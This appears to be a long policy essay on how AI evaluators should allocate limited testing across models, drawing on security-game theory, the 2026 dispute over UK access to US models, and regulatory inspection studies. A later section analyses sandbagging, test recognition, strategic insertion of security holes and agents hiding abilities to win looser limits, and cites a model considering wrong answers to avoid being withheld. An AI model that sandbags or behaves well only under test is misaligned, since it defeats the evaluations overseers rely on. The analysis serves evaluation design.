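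A second evaluation of the same model can add useful information. CAISI estimated that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the frontier overall, while the AI Security Institute found that in cyber security it performed like closed models released only four to seven months before it. Both estimates can be right, since they measure different things, but a government that relied only on CAISI's might expect more warning of cyber threats than it would get.

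### Security games with several defenders

*Robust Solutions for Multi-Defender Stackelberg Security Games*, by Mutzari, Aumann and Kraus (2022), studies security games in which several defenders protect the same targets. If defender $i$ covers target $t$ with probability $x_{i,t}$ and the defenders don't coordinate, the chance that at least one of them is there is

$$c_t = 1 - \prod_i (1 - x_{i,t}).$$

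Two defenders who each cover a target half the time therefore protect it only 75% of the time, because they sometimes turn up together.

Choosing separately can lead to larger losses. In the earlier example, an evaluator with one team did best against an adversary by testing A with probability two-thirds and B with probability one-third. If two institutes with one team each follow this plan independently, they test the same model in five rounds out of nine on average. Neither tests C, and the adversary can cause an average loss of 22.2 units by attacking B. A single evaluator with two teams could limit the average loss to 12.5 units by covering A 87.5% of the time, B 75% and C 37.5%.

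The institutes could get most of this benefit without sharing their weekly schedules. One would test A 87.5% of the time and C otherwise, while the other would test B 75% of the time and C otherwise. Both would sometimes test C in the same week, but the adversary could cause a loss of only 13.1 units.

Defenders who care only about their own targets can also protect too much. In the baseline model of *Multidefender Security Games* (2015), a defender loses $v$ if an attack on its target succeeds and pays $c$ to protect that target with certainty. A Nash equilibrium, in which no defender gains by changing its plan alone, exists if and only if $v \ge c$. In that equilibrium, every defender always protects its target. If they protected their targets any less, one defender could add slightly more protection than the others and divert the attacker to them. For example, if three institutes each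 paid 20 units to protect its own target, worth 50 units, they would together spend 60 units to prevent a single loss of 50.

Ties between targets cause a different problem. The standard assumption is that the attacker picks the tied target that is best for the defender, but several defenders may disagree about which target that is. Gan, Elkind and Wooldridge (2018) had each defender assume that the attacker would choose the tied target worst for that defender. An exact equilibrium need not exist in their model, so they looked for approximate ones, in which no defender can gain more than a small amount by changing its plan.

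Mutzari and colleagues object that different defenders then prepare for different attacks, although the attacker will make only one. Suppose Britain would lose 30 units and the United States 5 if A were attacked, and the reverse if B were attacked. If the attacker finds A and B equally attractive, each country plans for a loss of 30. But if the attacker values A even 1% more than they thought, it will certainly attack A, and the United States will lose only 5. A tiny error about the attacker therefore changes the outcome abruptly, and plans that were stable may no longer be.

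They solve this by assuming that the attacker's probability of choosing each target changes smoothly with what it would gain there. Under one common formula, if A's value to the attacker rises from 20 to 20.2 while B's stays at 20, the chance of an attack on A rises from 50% to about 55%, rather than to 100%. They prove that every game of this kind has an approximate equilibrium that still holds if the payoffs are slightly wrong, and give an efficient method for finding one.

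They also prove that defenders who cooperate can always find an agreement in the approximate α-core. No group can leave such an agreement and guarantee all its members more than a small gain, because the remaining defenders can retaliate. Under a stricter definition of stability, such an agreement may not exist. Retaliation is a weak threat between safety institutes, since an institute that withheld its findings to punish a partner would leave its own public exposed to the same models.

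### How the institutes coordinate

AISI and CAISI have a memorandum of understanding to share research and model testing, according to Transformer. They have published a joint assessment of Kimi K3.

Cavanaugh and Camilleri report that ten countries besides Britain have set up similar bodies. In November 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes led the first joint exercise of an international network of these bodies. They tested Meta's open-weight model Llama 3.1 405B on academic knowledge, performance in several languages, and its tendency to invent details about a text it was given. They found that small differences in method could change the results. Institutes need to understand such differences before they can rely on each other's work, but testing one model together doesn't spread their effort over more models.

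In October 2026, Britain and Canada agreed to share information on the risks and capabilities of frontier models and on good evaluation practice. They also agreed to explore staff exchanges and coordinated evaluations, according to the Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026). The announcement doesn't commit either country's institute to leave the testing of any model to the other.

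### The dispute over who tests first

A government can disrupt this cooperation by restricting access to models. On 24 September 2026, Politico's Sophia Cai and Joseph Bambridge reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with AISI until American testers had reviewed them. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) traces the request to the Office of the National Cyber Director. CNA's *White House asks OpenAI, Anthropic to hold models from British testers* attributes Politico's report to a senior administration official and a person familiar with the matter. A British official then confirmed the report to Bloomberg, whose account appears in Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*.

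The American official said that the White House wanted to secure US systems before partners received the models, and that this was its policy for every new frontier model. In practice, AISI's access varied. It tested GPT-6 Astra shortly before OpenAI released it in early September. But Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 on 1 September without giving it to AISI, the first time it had left the institute out of pre-release testing, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*.

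On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the administration had reversed its request. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026) reports that the White House, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately comment. LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests* links the change to lobbying by Narayan. Cavanaugh and Camilleri put the interruption at 17 days, which matches the time between the two newspaper reports. The delay was longer for Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic had released almost six weeks before the reversal.

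AISI's testing time depends on how long the American review lasts. If American testers used the first 20 of the 30 days that the June executive order asks for, AISI would have ten, too few for its top tier of testing. If they used all 30, it would have none. At the running example's rate of finding flaws, two evaluators with independent tests would reach 88% coverage of a model by working side by side for 30 days. If they took turns, they would reach only 66% in the same period, because only one team would be testing at a time.

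A short American head start could still be reasonable. If a model can break into government networks, officials need time to repair them before more people get access to the model. Taking turns would also cost less if the American testers shared their findings, since AISI could avoid repeating their tests.

### Three ways to divide the work

The simplest remedy is to divide the models among the evaluators. In the running example, giving B to one evaluator and C to the other leaves 4.0 units of harm, slightly more than the 3.8 under the joint plan, and each developer deals with only one evaluator. A partial division already exists. White House officials told AI companies in August 2026 that the government planned to review only closed models for security risks, according to GigaLaw's *White House to Exclude Review of Some AI Models for Security Risks*. AISI also tests open-weight models. But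 under a division, each model depends on a single evaluator, so if B's evaluator lost access and nobody stepped in, the remaining harm would rise to 7.9 units.

Evaluators could instead divide the risks, so that one tests every model for cyber attack risks and another tests every model for chemical risks. They would then avoid each building the same expensive tests. AISI spent five months building a simulated company network called Zero Energy, and GPT-6.2 Astra broke through it in just over five hours, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). CAISI and Scale AI have developed DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions with both harmless and dangerous uses. Scale has run it on about 30 models and found that they usually answered even when they recognised the possible danger, FedScoop reports.

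If evaluators divide the risks among themselves, each needs access to every model, which also multiplies the setup work. In the example with a cyber specialist and a chemistry specialist, a week of setup per model raises the remaining harm from 6.2 to 7.4 units, although dividing the models would be slightly worse, at 7.8. Some dangers also don't fit within a single specialism. An agent that escapes its test environment to cheat on a task might use hacking skills, but a cyber benchmark wouldn't necessarily reveal its willingness to use them this way.

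A third remedy is for evaluators to accept each other's results after spot checks. They don't need to trust each other much. Suppose another institute reports six weeks of clean tests on B, and an evaluator must choose between testing B and an untested C. The evaluator should start with C unless it thinks there is more than a 74% chance that the report is worthless.

However, spot checks would take a long time to expose a poor evaluator. If two of an institute's ten reports in a year were false and its partner repeated two at random, the partner would have only a 38% chance of picking at least one false report. Repeating five would raise the chance to 78% but cost much more. Gujarat's back-checks had an advantage because each audit contained many separate readings to sample.

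Of these remedies, only accepting other evaluators' results could have given AISI information about Mythos 5.1 while AISI had no access to the model. American testers would have had to share their findings in confidence, and AISI could not have run a spot check without access.

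## How do adversarial rules perform when the developer is not an adversary?

A security game assumes an adversary who studies the testing plan and exploits its weakest points. Most developers probably don't behave this way, so a plan designed for an adversary may work poorly for evaluating them.

When failures occur by chance, the evaluator can rely on its estimates of how likely each flaw is. A developer that wants its flaws found also makes the search easier by telling the evaluator where to look. Suppose this help cuts the average search time, $k$, from 4 weeks to 3 in the running example. Under the plan for chance failures, expected harm then falls from 3.8 units to 2.7, as much as it would with four extra weeks of testing.

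A developer that only wants to save money will skip safety work if the expected penalty is less than the savings, and the adversarial plan can make skipping worthwhile. Suppose skipping the work saves 5 units, the penalty is 20, and testing exposes skipped work as often as it would find a flaw. Under the plan for chance failures, every developer faces an expected penalty of at least 7 units, so all three do the work. Under the adversarial plan, Model C, which was already the most likely to have a flaw, gets so little testing that its developer faces an expected penalty of only 2.9 units and skips the work.

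Finally, an attacker or developer may try to exploit gaps in the testing but misjudge where they are. This case lies between chance and the perfect adversary of the security game.

### What each mistake costs

The table compares the plans for the running example. Chance produces an average of only 0.32 flaws across the three models (0.02 + 0.10 + 0.20), so an adversary who always plants a flaw is a harsher test. In the last column, the adversary therefore plants one flaw, in the model of its choice, 32% of the time, which gives the same average.

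| Plan | Weeks on A, B, C | Harm if flaws arise by chance | Harm if an adversary always plants a flaw | Harm if it plants one 32% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| For chance failures | 1.9, 5.5, 4.6 | 3.77 | 62.9 | 20.1 |
| Equal split | 4, 4, 4 | 4.05 | 36.8 | 11.8 |
| Adversarial | 7.1, 4.3, 0.6 | 5.46 | 17.1 | 5.46 |

When flaws arise by chance, the adversarial plan misses 17% of those in A, 34% of those in B and 85% of those in C. Weighting these by the expected harm from each model gives

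$$2(0.171) + 5(0.341) + 4(0.854) \approx 5.46.$$

That is 45% more than the best plan leaves, and more than an equal split does. Most of the excess comes from C, which the adversarial plan barely tests.

The adversarial plan also leaves 5.46 units in the last column. Under this plan, each flaw adds an average of 17.1 units wherever it is, and there are 0.32 flaws, regardless of who or what put them there. *Incentive-Aware AI Safety*, the proposal by Kim and colleagues discussed earlier, leaves open what guarantees a security game can offer against weaker attackers. In this example, the adversarial plan offers the same guarantee against all of them.

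Let $p$ be the probability that an adversary, rather than chance, decides where the flaws are. The two plans do equally well when

$$3.77(1-p) + 20.13p = 5.46, \qquad p = \frac{5.46 - 3.77}{20.13 - 3.77} \approx 0.10.$$

The threshold is low because preparing for an adversary who doesn't exist adds 1.7 units of harm, while overlooking a real one adds 14.7.

The equal split does better than either of these two plans when the probability of an adversary is between about 3% and 18%. At 10%, it leaves 4.8 units, while the other two plans each leave 5.46.

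### How far the threshold depends on the numbers

Changing one assumption at a time moves the 10% threshold as follows.

| Change to the example | Probability of an adversary above which the adversarial plan beats the plan for chance failures |
|---|---|
| None | 10% |
| The adversary always succeeds in planting a flaw | 4% |
| A flaw in A causes 1,000 units of harm, not 100 | 6% |
| The evaluator has 6 weeks, not 12 | 8% |
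| The evaluator has 24 weeks | 10% |
| A's chance of a flaw is 10%, not 2% (the adversary's success rate rises to 40% to match) | 17% |

The last change also leaves the evaluator with much less to lose by choosing the wrong plan. If A is as likely to have a flaw as B, the plan for chance failures already gives A a lot of testing, so the two plans are nearly the same. The evaluator then loses 0.4 units through needless suspicion or 1.8 through misplaced trust. The choice matters most when the evaluator believes that the model that could do the most harm is also the least likely to have a flaw, which is what many people believe about the flagship models of careful developers.

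Nobody has measured the probability of an adversary, and it is easy to overestimate. It covers only an adversary who can choose among A, B and C, not a developer hiding a flaw in its own model. A probability of 10% is high for a saboteur with access to several companies, but more reasonable for misusers if jailbreaks work on nearly every model.

### Terrorists and hurricanes

Homeland security researchers faced this problem after the attacks of September 2001 and Hurricane Katrina in 2005, when the American government had to protect the same cities from both terrorism and natural disasters. Golany, Kaplan and colleagues (2009), in *Nature plays with dice*, solved the two problems separately for a defender with a limited budget. They found that the defender should concentrate its spending where it has the most effect if the threat is random, but spread it to reduce the damage at the most vulnerable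 sites if the opponent is strategic.

The running example seems to show the opposite, since the adversarial plan gives A well over half the time and the plan for chance failures is more even. *Nature plays with dice* assumes that each unit of spending has the same effect as the last, so a defender against chance should do all it can at the best site before moving to the next. If each week of testing added 10 percentage points of coverage, the evaluator would spend 10 weeks on B, two on C and none on A. In the running example, returns diminish, so the evaluator moves on sooner. It is therefore not safe for evaluators to assume that testing should be more concentrated against chance failures than against an adversary.

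Zhuang and Bier (2007), in *Balancing Terrorism and Natural Disasters*, put both threats into one model and let the attacker choose how hard to try. A defender that spends on both should continue until another dollar does equal good against each. But the good done against an attacker depends on the attacker's response. In one of their examples, the chance that an attack succeeds is

$$\frac{a}{10(a + d + 1)},$$

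where $a$ is the attacker's effort and $d$ is the defence. For an attacker who values success at 500, the best effort is 6.1 with no defence. It rises to 12.5 when $d$ reaches 11.5, then falls to zero at 49. Moderate defence thus provokes more effort. Raising $d$ from 0 to 11.5 lowers the chance of a successful attack from 8.6% to 5.0%, whereas a defender who expected the effort to stay the same would have predicted 3.3%. Something similar could happen with jailbreaks, if better safeguards lead determined misusers to spend longer on each attempt.

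Adding targets weakens the case for defending against attackers, because they can move to whichever target is less protected. In Zhuang and Bier's example, a defender with one city should guard it against terrorism only. If there is also a second city that attracts the terrorist more, the defender should protect the first only against natural disasters. Zhuang and Bier concluded that the Department of Homeland Security may have put too much emphasis on terrorism. They did not extend this criticism to measures such as intelligence and border security, which protect every target at once. For AI, the equivalent might be vetting the contractors who supply training data to several developers.

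Evaluators have an advantage over governments because the same test can find both accidental flaws and sabotage, whereas a flood wall doesn't stop a bomber. In *Defending against terrorism, natural disaster, and all hazards*, Hausken, Bier and Zhuang (2009) call protection that works against both terrorism and natural disaster "all-hazards", and treat it as a third option alongside protection against only one of them. Much of AI testing is all-hazards in this sense, although a saboteur may hide a flaw behind a trigger that ordinary tests never include.

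Shan and Zhuang (2013), in *Hybrid defensive resource allocations in the face of partially strategic attackers*, come closest to the calculation above. They divided $675 million, the federal security grants for 2004, among 47 American urban areas according to the property losses expected from terrorism. As in the running example, protection has exponentially diminishing returns. The attacker is either strategic or picks at random among the most valuable 1, 2, 5 or 47 areas. Combining these four options for the random choice with three assumptions about how well protection works gives 12 cases.

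In every case, the plan for a strategic attacker did better when the chance of facing one was at least 27%. When Shan and Zhuang varied the budget, the required chance rose to as much as 42%, and they acknowledge extreme cases where it passes 50%. Their results support the general finding that wrongly planning for an adversary does less harm than wrongly assuming there isn't one, but they don't support any particular threshold. Their random attacker also mostly chooses among the richest cities, which the strategic plan protects anyway. In the running example, by contrast, chance flaws are most common in C, the least harmful model, so needless suspicion does more harm than in their study.

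When the random attacker was equally likely to choose any of the 47 areas, all the plans were identical. The two plans in the running example are also the same if every model has the same $q$. An evaluator that gives A less time is therefore relying on its evidence that A is safer, not just on the absence of an adversary.

### Attackers who choose badly

The standard security game assumes that the attacker always picks the best target. The economists Richard McKelvey and Thomas Palfrey proposed a more forgiving assumption in 1995, called quantal response. People choose better options more often, but not always, and costly mistakes are rarer than cheap ones. In the usual version, an attacker who would gain $u_i$ from target $i$ chooses it with probability

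$$\frac{e^{\lambda u_i}}{\sum_j e^{\lambda u_j}}.$$

The constant $\lambda$ measures how accurately the attacker chooses. The attacker chooses at random when $\lambda$ is zero and approaches the perfect adversary as $\lambda$ grows.

Suppose an adversary always plants a flaw and the evaluator uses the plan for chance failures. A perfect adversary causes 62.9 units of harm on average. One with $\lambda$ at 0.02 attacks A only 59% of the time and causes 41, and one that chooses entirely at random causes 27. The adversarial plan holds the average to 17.1 against all three, and no other plan does better against any of them, so an adversary's mistakes alone are no reason to abandon that plan.

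Adversarial rules become a problem when the attacker wants something other than harm. Suppose a thief would gain 5 units from a flaw in A, 10 from one in B and 20 from one in C, while the harm to the public is still 100, 50 and 20. A security game would make the three equally attractive to the thief by spending 1.2 weeks on A, 4.0 on B and 6.8 on C. The calculation relies on the thief settling the tie in the evaluator's favour by attacking C, which causes 3.7 units of harm. A thief who picks among the three at random causes an average of 32, because A has hardly been tested. The Coast Guard's patrol program in Boston models attackers with quantal response instead of assuming they are perfectly rational.

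Developers can also respond imperfectly, which weakens the argument for concentrating audits. In the earlier example of ten developers, one audit spread over all of them deterred nobody, while the same audit drawn from a named group of seven deterred all seven. If each developer instead follows quantal response with $\lambda = 0.5$, an average of 3.8 developers do the safety work when the audit is spread over all ten, and 4.3 do it when seven are named. The advantage of naming a group nearly disappears because developers no longer all switch at the same expected penalty.

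### Attackers who cannot see the plan

An adversary may also never learn the allocation, in which case it has to guess and the evaluator no longer gains from committing to a plan in public. Korzhyk, Yin and colleagues (2011), in *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games*, showed that the defender's best strategy usually stays the same in security games, although it would change in many other games. If any team that can cover a group of targets can also cover just some of them, the best plan to commit to is also an equilibrium plan when neither side sees the other's choice. Evaluators meet this condition, because a team that can test A and B can also test A alone. They therefore don't need to know how much the adversary can see.

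In the running example, an adversary that cannot see the evaluator's plan would choose each model one-third of the time. If it favoured A, the evaluator would move more weeks of testing to A, and the adversary would do better by choosing another model. If the adversary chooses evenly, the evaluator's best response is the adversarial plan.

These results often fail when the attacker can hit several targets, as Korzhyk and colleagues also found. Even the plan for a watching attacker may then need to change. If the attacker can hit two models at once, an evaluator with one team should test A 80% of the time instead of 67%, and B 20% instead of 33%, which limits the combined loss to 60 units instead of 67. An attacker could realistically hit more than one model by attacking data that several developers share.

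### What suspicion costs

None of these formulas accounts for how the plan affects the developer's goodwill, on which voluntary testing depends. The adversarial plan is most demanding for A's careful developer, which has to give the evaluator 7.1 weeks with its flagship instead of 1.9. If it refuses and the evaluator tests only B and C, the expected harm from chance flaws is 4.0 units, less than if it had agreed to the plan. But A is then untested, and a saboteur who succeeds 32% of the time could use it to cause 32 units of harm on average.

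A developer might instead keep cooperating formally while its staff stop volunteering information. Suppose this raises $k$ from 4 weeks to 5 under the adversarial plan. The expected harm from chance flaws then rises from 5.5 to 6.6 units, and the probability that the developer is an adversary must be 17%, up from 10%, to justify the plan. Nobody knows how much less candid staff would become. The change may be small, because an evaluator can explain extra weeks on a flagship by the harm a flaw could do, without accusing anyone. Searching staff messages for signs of concealment would be harder to explain.

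*Responsive Regulation* (1992), by Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite, makes the best-known case for starting with trust. They argue that a regulator should first try persuasion, then warnings, then increasingly severe penalties, and should return to milder measures when the firm improves. Persuasion is cheap, and many firms want to comply. Treating those firms as suspects can destroy the goodwill that made them careful. Firms that care only about money also have a reason to cooperate if they know the regulator can escalate to severe penalties. A firm that has ignored several chances to improve will also find it harder to call the punishment unfair.

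An AI evaluator could first ask the developer for its own list of weaknesses and test a sample of them. If the list was incomplete, the evaluator could demand deeper access, then publish its concerns or refer the case to a regulator. The European Commission could use fines as the final step, but AISI has few stronger measures to turn to.

A developer with something to hide can imitate a cooperative one. Suppose 10% of developers are concealing a flaw, and that 95% of honest developers and 90% of concealing ones answer questions promptly. A prompt answer lowers the estimated chance of concealment only from 10% to 9.5%. An evaluator learns more from behaviour that is hard to fake. If 95% of honest developers but only 20% of concealing ones would let evaluators interview staff freely, agreeing to interviews lowers the estimate from 10% to 2.3%. Evaluators should therefore base their trust on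 access that could expose a lie and give very little weight to courtesy.

Imitating a developer's behavior is most dangerous when the developer's first failure is also its worst. Ayres and Braithwaite's regulator learns from minor violations before it faces a major one. But a developer may behave perfectly until it releases a model with a catastrophic flaw, giving the evaluator no such warning. Starting cooperatively therefore suits frequent, modest harms better than rare, extreme ones, which require some deep testing before there is any sign of bad faith.

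### When the model underperforms on purpose

An honest developer can still submit a model that misleads the evaluator. The model might sandbag, which means deliberately doing worse on a test than it could, or it might behave well during tests and badly afterwards. Either would defeat the evaluation without the developer's knowledge.

Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues (2025), in *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour*, give an example in which a company runs 1,000 tests on a coding assistant and, if it passes them all, uses it for 10,000 tasks. There is a 50% chance that the assistant is misaligned, meaning that it wants to insert security holes in the code. If a misaligned assistant inserted them at a fixed rate of 1%, it would almost certainly fail a test, and passing every test would reduce the odds that the assistant is misaligned to less than 1 in 20,000.

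A strategic assistant chooses how often to misbehave. If it cannot tell tests from real work, and gains only from the holes it inserts, its best choice is to misbehave about once in every 1,000 tasks. It then has a 37% chance of passing and inserts an average of ten holes if it does. Testing still helps, because it catches most misaligned assistants and leads the rest to misbehave less often. But an assistant with a clean record now has a 27% chance of being misaligned, so the company should be far less reassured by the same result.

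If the assistant can always recognise a test, it behaves well there and the evaluator learns nothing from a pass. Even if it can recognise only some tests, it can behave well until it sees an unmistakable sign that the work is real. Kovařík and colleagues show that when real work often contains such signs, testing can be completely uninformative, however many tests the company runs. If instead it is the tests that often contain recognisable clues, the assistant may take the absence of clues as a sign of real work, misbehave, and get caught on a realistic test. An evaluator should therefore check whether deployment has features that no test could imitate, as well as whether its tests look artificial.

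Some AI models can already recognise tests. Bergemann, Koh and Morris (2026), in *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control*, cite research in which frontier models distinguished records of tests from records of real use with accuracy well above chance. They also cite Anthropic's finding that its model Opus 5 could make this distinction when asked, though it rarely mentioned the distinction in more realistic tests. A model that recognises a test does not necessarily exploit it. In a case that Kovařík and colleagues reproduce, Claude 3.7 considered giving wrong answers to a biology test because a high score would prevent its release, then decided that this might be a test of its ethics and answered correctly.

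The adversarial plan doesn't help with a sandbagging model. Such a model can mislead the evaluator about itself, but it doesn't choose among A, B and C, so there is no reason to make them equally attractive. More weeks of the same tests may not help either. Suppose sandbagging hides half the possible flaws in A from any amount of ordinary testing. The rule of equal marginal returns would then give A almost no time, because the flaws that testing can find account for only one unit of expected harm. The evaluator would do better to spend money on overcoming that limit, for instance with more realistic tests, further training to bring out hidden abilities, or monitoring after release.

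Rules that respond to test scores can also give a model a reason to sandbag. Bergemann and colleagues study a designer who tests an AI agent and then decides how much it may do, for example by setting a spending limit. The agent can hide an ability but cannot fake one it lacks, so the designer can prevent sandbagging only if a higher score never brings a tighter limit.

Whether this restriction matters depends on how the agent's bias, the gap between what it wants and what the designer wants, changes with capability. If more capable agents are less biased, the designer would want to give them looser limits anyway, and testing works as well as if it revealed everything. If they are more biased, testing achieves nothing, and the designer's best option is to set one limit for all agents. In one of the paper's examples, an agent with a capability of 0.8 has a bias of 0.22 and should get a limit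 of 0.78, while an agent with a capability of 1 has a bias of 0.30 and should get a limit of 0.70. The stronger agent would therefore pretend to be the weaker one to get the looser limit.

AISI's tiers and the American capability threshold have this troublesome design, because a high score brings more scrutiny and perhaps more restrictions. The theoretical model is preliminary and very simple, and it assumes that the agent has information about the rule and acts to protect its future freedom. *Dynamic Mechanism and Information Design in AI-Agent Environments* (Tian, 2026) extends it to repeated interactions, in which future permissions can reward good behaviour today. This resembles Ayres and Braithwaite's scale of responses, applied to the AI system instead of the company. It has the same weakness if an AI system can behave well just until it has the permissions it needs for its goals.

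### Mixed rules

An evaluator unsure which of these situations it faces can combine rules. A common suggestion is to allocate most of the budget by estimated risk and keep a reserve for models chosen at random. The table compares this rule, with a reserve of 20% (2.4 weeks), to alternatives in the running example. As before, the adversary plants a flaw 32% of the time. It knows the rule but not the result of any random draw.

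| Rule | Harm if flaws arise by chance | Harm with an adversary | Average if an adversary is 10% likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan for chance failures | 3.77 | 20.1 | 5.41 |
| 20% reserve for one model at random | 3.92 | 20.9 | 5.61 |
| 20% reserve for A | 3.92 | 13.5 | 4.87 |
| At least 3 weeks for each model | 3.85 | 15.1 | 4.98 |
| Equal split | 4.05 | 11.8 | 4.82 |
| Best plan for a 10% chance of an adversary | 4.17 | 10.2 | 4.78 |

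Even against the adversary, the random reserve does worse than no reserve, because it reaches A only one time in three and takes time from A's regular testing. Giving the whole reserve to A, where a flaw would do the most harm, protects far better against the adversary and does as well as the random reserve when the developer is not one. Guaranteeing each model 3 weeks also does better than the random reserve in both cases.

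Shan and Zhuang's method finds the best plan by minimising the average harm over the two kinds of attacker. Here it gives A 4.6 weeks, B 4.2 and C 3.3. A's share grows as an adversary becomes more likely, reaching 6.1 weeks at 20%, and beyond about 47% the best plan is the adversarial one. The equal split comes within 1% of the best plan when the probability of an adversary is 5% or 10%, so an evaluator who cannot estimate that probability loses little by dividing the time equally. This is partly luck, because in this example the most harmful model is also the least likely to have a flaw, and the two nearly cancel out.

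Random selection is better justified when the evaluator uses a cheap test to decide which models deserve a deep one. In the earlier example with 20 models, the evaluator spent 15 weeks on deep tests of the few that a quick screen had flagged. A model that sandbags on the screen, or that its developer has trained to pass, would never get a deep test. If the evaluator instead spends 3 of the 15 weeks on one randomly chosen model that passed, the share of chance flaws it finds falls from 53% to 49%, and it still has only a 3% chance in each round of catching a flawed model that always passes the screen.

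That is too small a chance to deter many developers unless the penalty is very large. The reserve is more useful for measuring how many flaws the screen misses. For this, the evaluator must make the draw itself and accept no substitutes for models that are inconvenient to test. The deep test must also use methods that a sandbagging model is unlikely to recognise, or the model will pass that test too.

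## What happened when other inspectorates changed their rules?

Regulators of factories, workplaces and taxpayers also have too few inspectors to check everyone, so they have to choose whom to inspect. Some have let researchers measure the effects of different rules for choosing.

### Extra inspections in Gujarat

The researchers who ran the auditor experiment in Gujarat also worked with the state's pollution regulator to test a simpler idea, inspecting more often. *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018) reports that doubling the inspection rate increased compliance only slightly.

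The experiment began in August 2009 and covered 960 plants. The researchers randomly chose half of them to be inspected more often, and the regulator had to assign the extra visits at random too. The *Supplement to "The Value of Regulatory Discretion"* (2018) reports that officials who decided on penalties did not know which group a plant belonged to. A survey team then took its own pollution readings and kept them from the regulator. About 18% of plants did not complete this survey, mostly because they had closed, but the extra inspections did not increase closures.

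At plants with neither extra inspections nor the new audits, 61% of readings met the legal limit. Extra inspections raised this by about 4 percentage points, an increase that could be due to chance. The share of readings below twice the limit hardly changed, so the extra inspections mainly moved some plants from just above the limit to just below it.

The regulator could close a plant or cut off its electricity, but it did this only to extreme polluters. Microeconomic Insights' *More Precise Regulation can Lower Pollution in India* explains that an average plant would escape punishment even if inspectors came every day. The experiment doubled the audit probability $a$ in the deterrence condition $a \times d \times F \ge g$, but the penalty $F$ stayed near zero for most plants. The extra visits found many more plants above the limit, but no additional plants at five or ten times the limit,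 because the regulator was already visiting those.

When the regulator chose which plants to inspect, it inspected half of them less than once a year and those it expected to be dirtiest up to ten times. It relied on information beyond its own measurements. In the year after the survey, plants whose confidential readings were at least five times the limit received 0.67 more inspections than plants within the limit, even after Duflo and colleagues accounted for the regulator's recent readings and penalties.

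"The Value of Regulatory Discretion" estimates that inspections chosen by the regulator reduce pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones. This estimate comes from a model fitted to the paper's field experiment, since no plants received extra inspections at the regulator's discretion. It also compares the regulator's choices only with random selection, which is a low standard for a regulator that knows something about its plants.

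Random assignment worked well in the auditor experiment, where it was used to choose the inspectors, but here it was used to choose whom to inspect, which wasted what the regulator knew. An AI evaluator could therefore accept random assignment of evaluators and still use judgement to choose which models to evaluate.

Duflo and colleagues also simulated the best rule for 900 imaginary plants with an average of 1.47 inspections each. When the regulator could observe only 15% of the variation in pollution, the best rule concentrated inspections on the plants that looked dirtiest. Spreading them out worked better when the regulator could observe 60%, because it could be confident that moderately dirty plants would respond too. In the three-model example, poor estimates were instead a reason to split time equally, because the first week on any model prevents some harm. A visit to a moderately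 dirty plant may change nothing if the likely penalty is less than the cost of running its equipment.

### Choosing workplaces by expected injuries

Inspections by the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) had a clearer effect. From 1999 to 2014, OSHA listed the workplaces that reported the highest injury rates in hazardous industries. When a local office could not inspect its whole list, software randomly chose which workplaces to inspect. *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting* (Johnson, Levine and Toffel, 2023) used this random selection as an experiment and found that each inspection led to 2.4 fewer serious injuries over the next five years, a fall of 9%.

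Johnson and colleagues' sample contains 16,141 listings from 2001 to 2010, and some workplaces appear in more than one year. The study's online appendix shows that OSHA did not follow the lottery perfectly. By the end of the year after listing, the agency had inspected 73% of the workplaces drawn and 6% of the others. Four years after listing, the figures were 78% and 28%. A simple comparison of the two groups would therefore understate the effect of an inspection.

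The injury data came from employers, which could bias the result either way. An inspection might prompt a company to keep fuller records, or to hide injuries so that inspectors stay away. About 15% of the sample had no later injury data, but this was equally common in both groups.

Several differences could explain why random inspections worked better for OSHA than in Gujarat. OSHA's lottery drew only from workplaces with bad injury records. On its main list, injuries that led to time off, restricted work or a transfer averaged 12.8 a year per 100 full-time workers, compared with 2.3 across the private sector. OSHA also typically fined employers when it found violations, not only in extreme cases. Finally, OSHA inspectors walked through the site and discussed its hazards, so an employer could learn about problems it had missed, whereas a factory that leaves its pollution equipment switched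 off already knows why its emissions are high.

Johnson and colleagues then asked whether OSHA could have prevented more injuries with the same number of inspections. OSHA's lists relied on old records. The 2008 list, for instance, used injuries from 2006, and a workplace that was dangerous then might have improved. The researchers used machine learning to compare two alternatives. The first sends inspectors where the most injuries are predicted, and the second sends them where an inspection is predicted to prevent the most injuries. The second could have prevented up to twice as many injuries as OSHA's rule, and the first nearly as many as the second. *Making Workplaces Safer Through Machine Learning*, in The Regulatory Review, estimates that OSHA could have prevented up to 16,000 more injuries over the decade, worth nearly $1 billion.

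The second rule follows the principle of equal marginal returns, but the effect of an inspection is harder to predict than the number of injuries. In a check on the 2007 to 2010 lists, the estimated benefit was 0.8 to 1.0 fewer injuries a year for workplaces chosen by predicted injuries and 0.6 to 0.7 fewer for those chosen by predicted effect. The margins of error are too wide to say which rule is better.

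The three-model example shows why the simpler rule can do almost as well. Suppose C's developer repairs only half the flaws the evaluator finds. A plan based on expected harm alone would then leave 5.15 units, while one that allowed for the developer's poor response would leave 5.00. The difference becomes important only in extreme cases, such as if C's developer repaired nothing, when the two plans would leave 6.5 and 5.4 units. An evaluator can therefore choose mainly by expected harm, as long as it stops spending time on developers that ignore its findings.

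These gains are calculations from past data, and OSHA did not test either rule in the field. They apply only to workplaces with at least 40 employees in hazardous industries. Employers might also behave differently once they understood a new rule.

### Keeping some chance in tax audits

The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) audits the returns most likely to be wrong in order to recover unpaid tax. It also audits a separate random sample of about 15,000 returns a year to estimate how much tax goes unpaid nationwide.

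*Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation* (Henderson, Chugg and colleagues, 2022) examined whether one set of audits could do both jobs. The researchers treated the random audits from 2006 to 2014 as the whole population of taxpayers. In each simulated year, a selection rule chose 600 returns from more than 10,000, and the researchers looked up what the real audits had found. The rules could use the results only after a year's delay.

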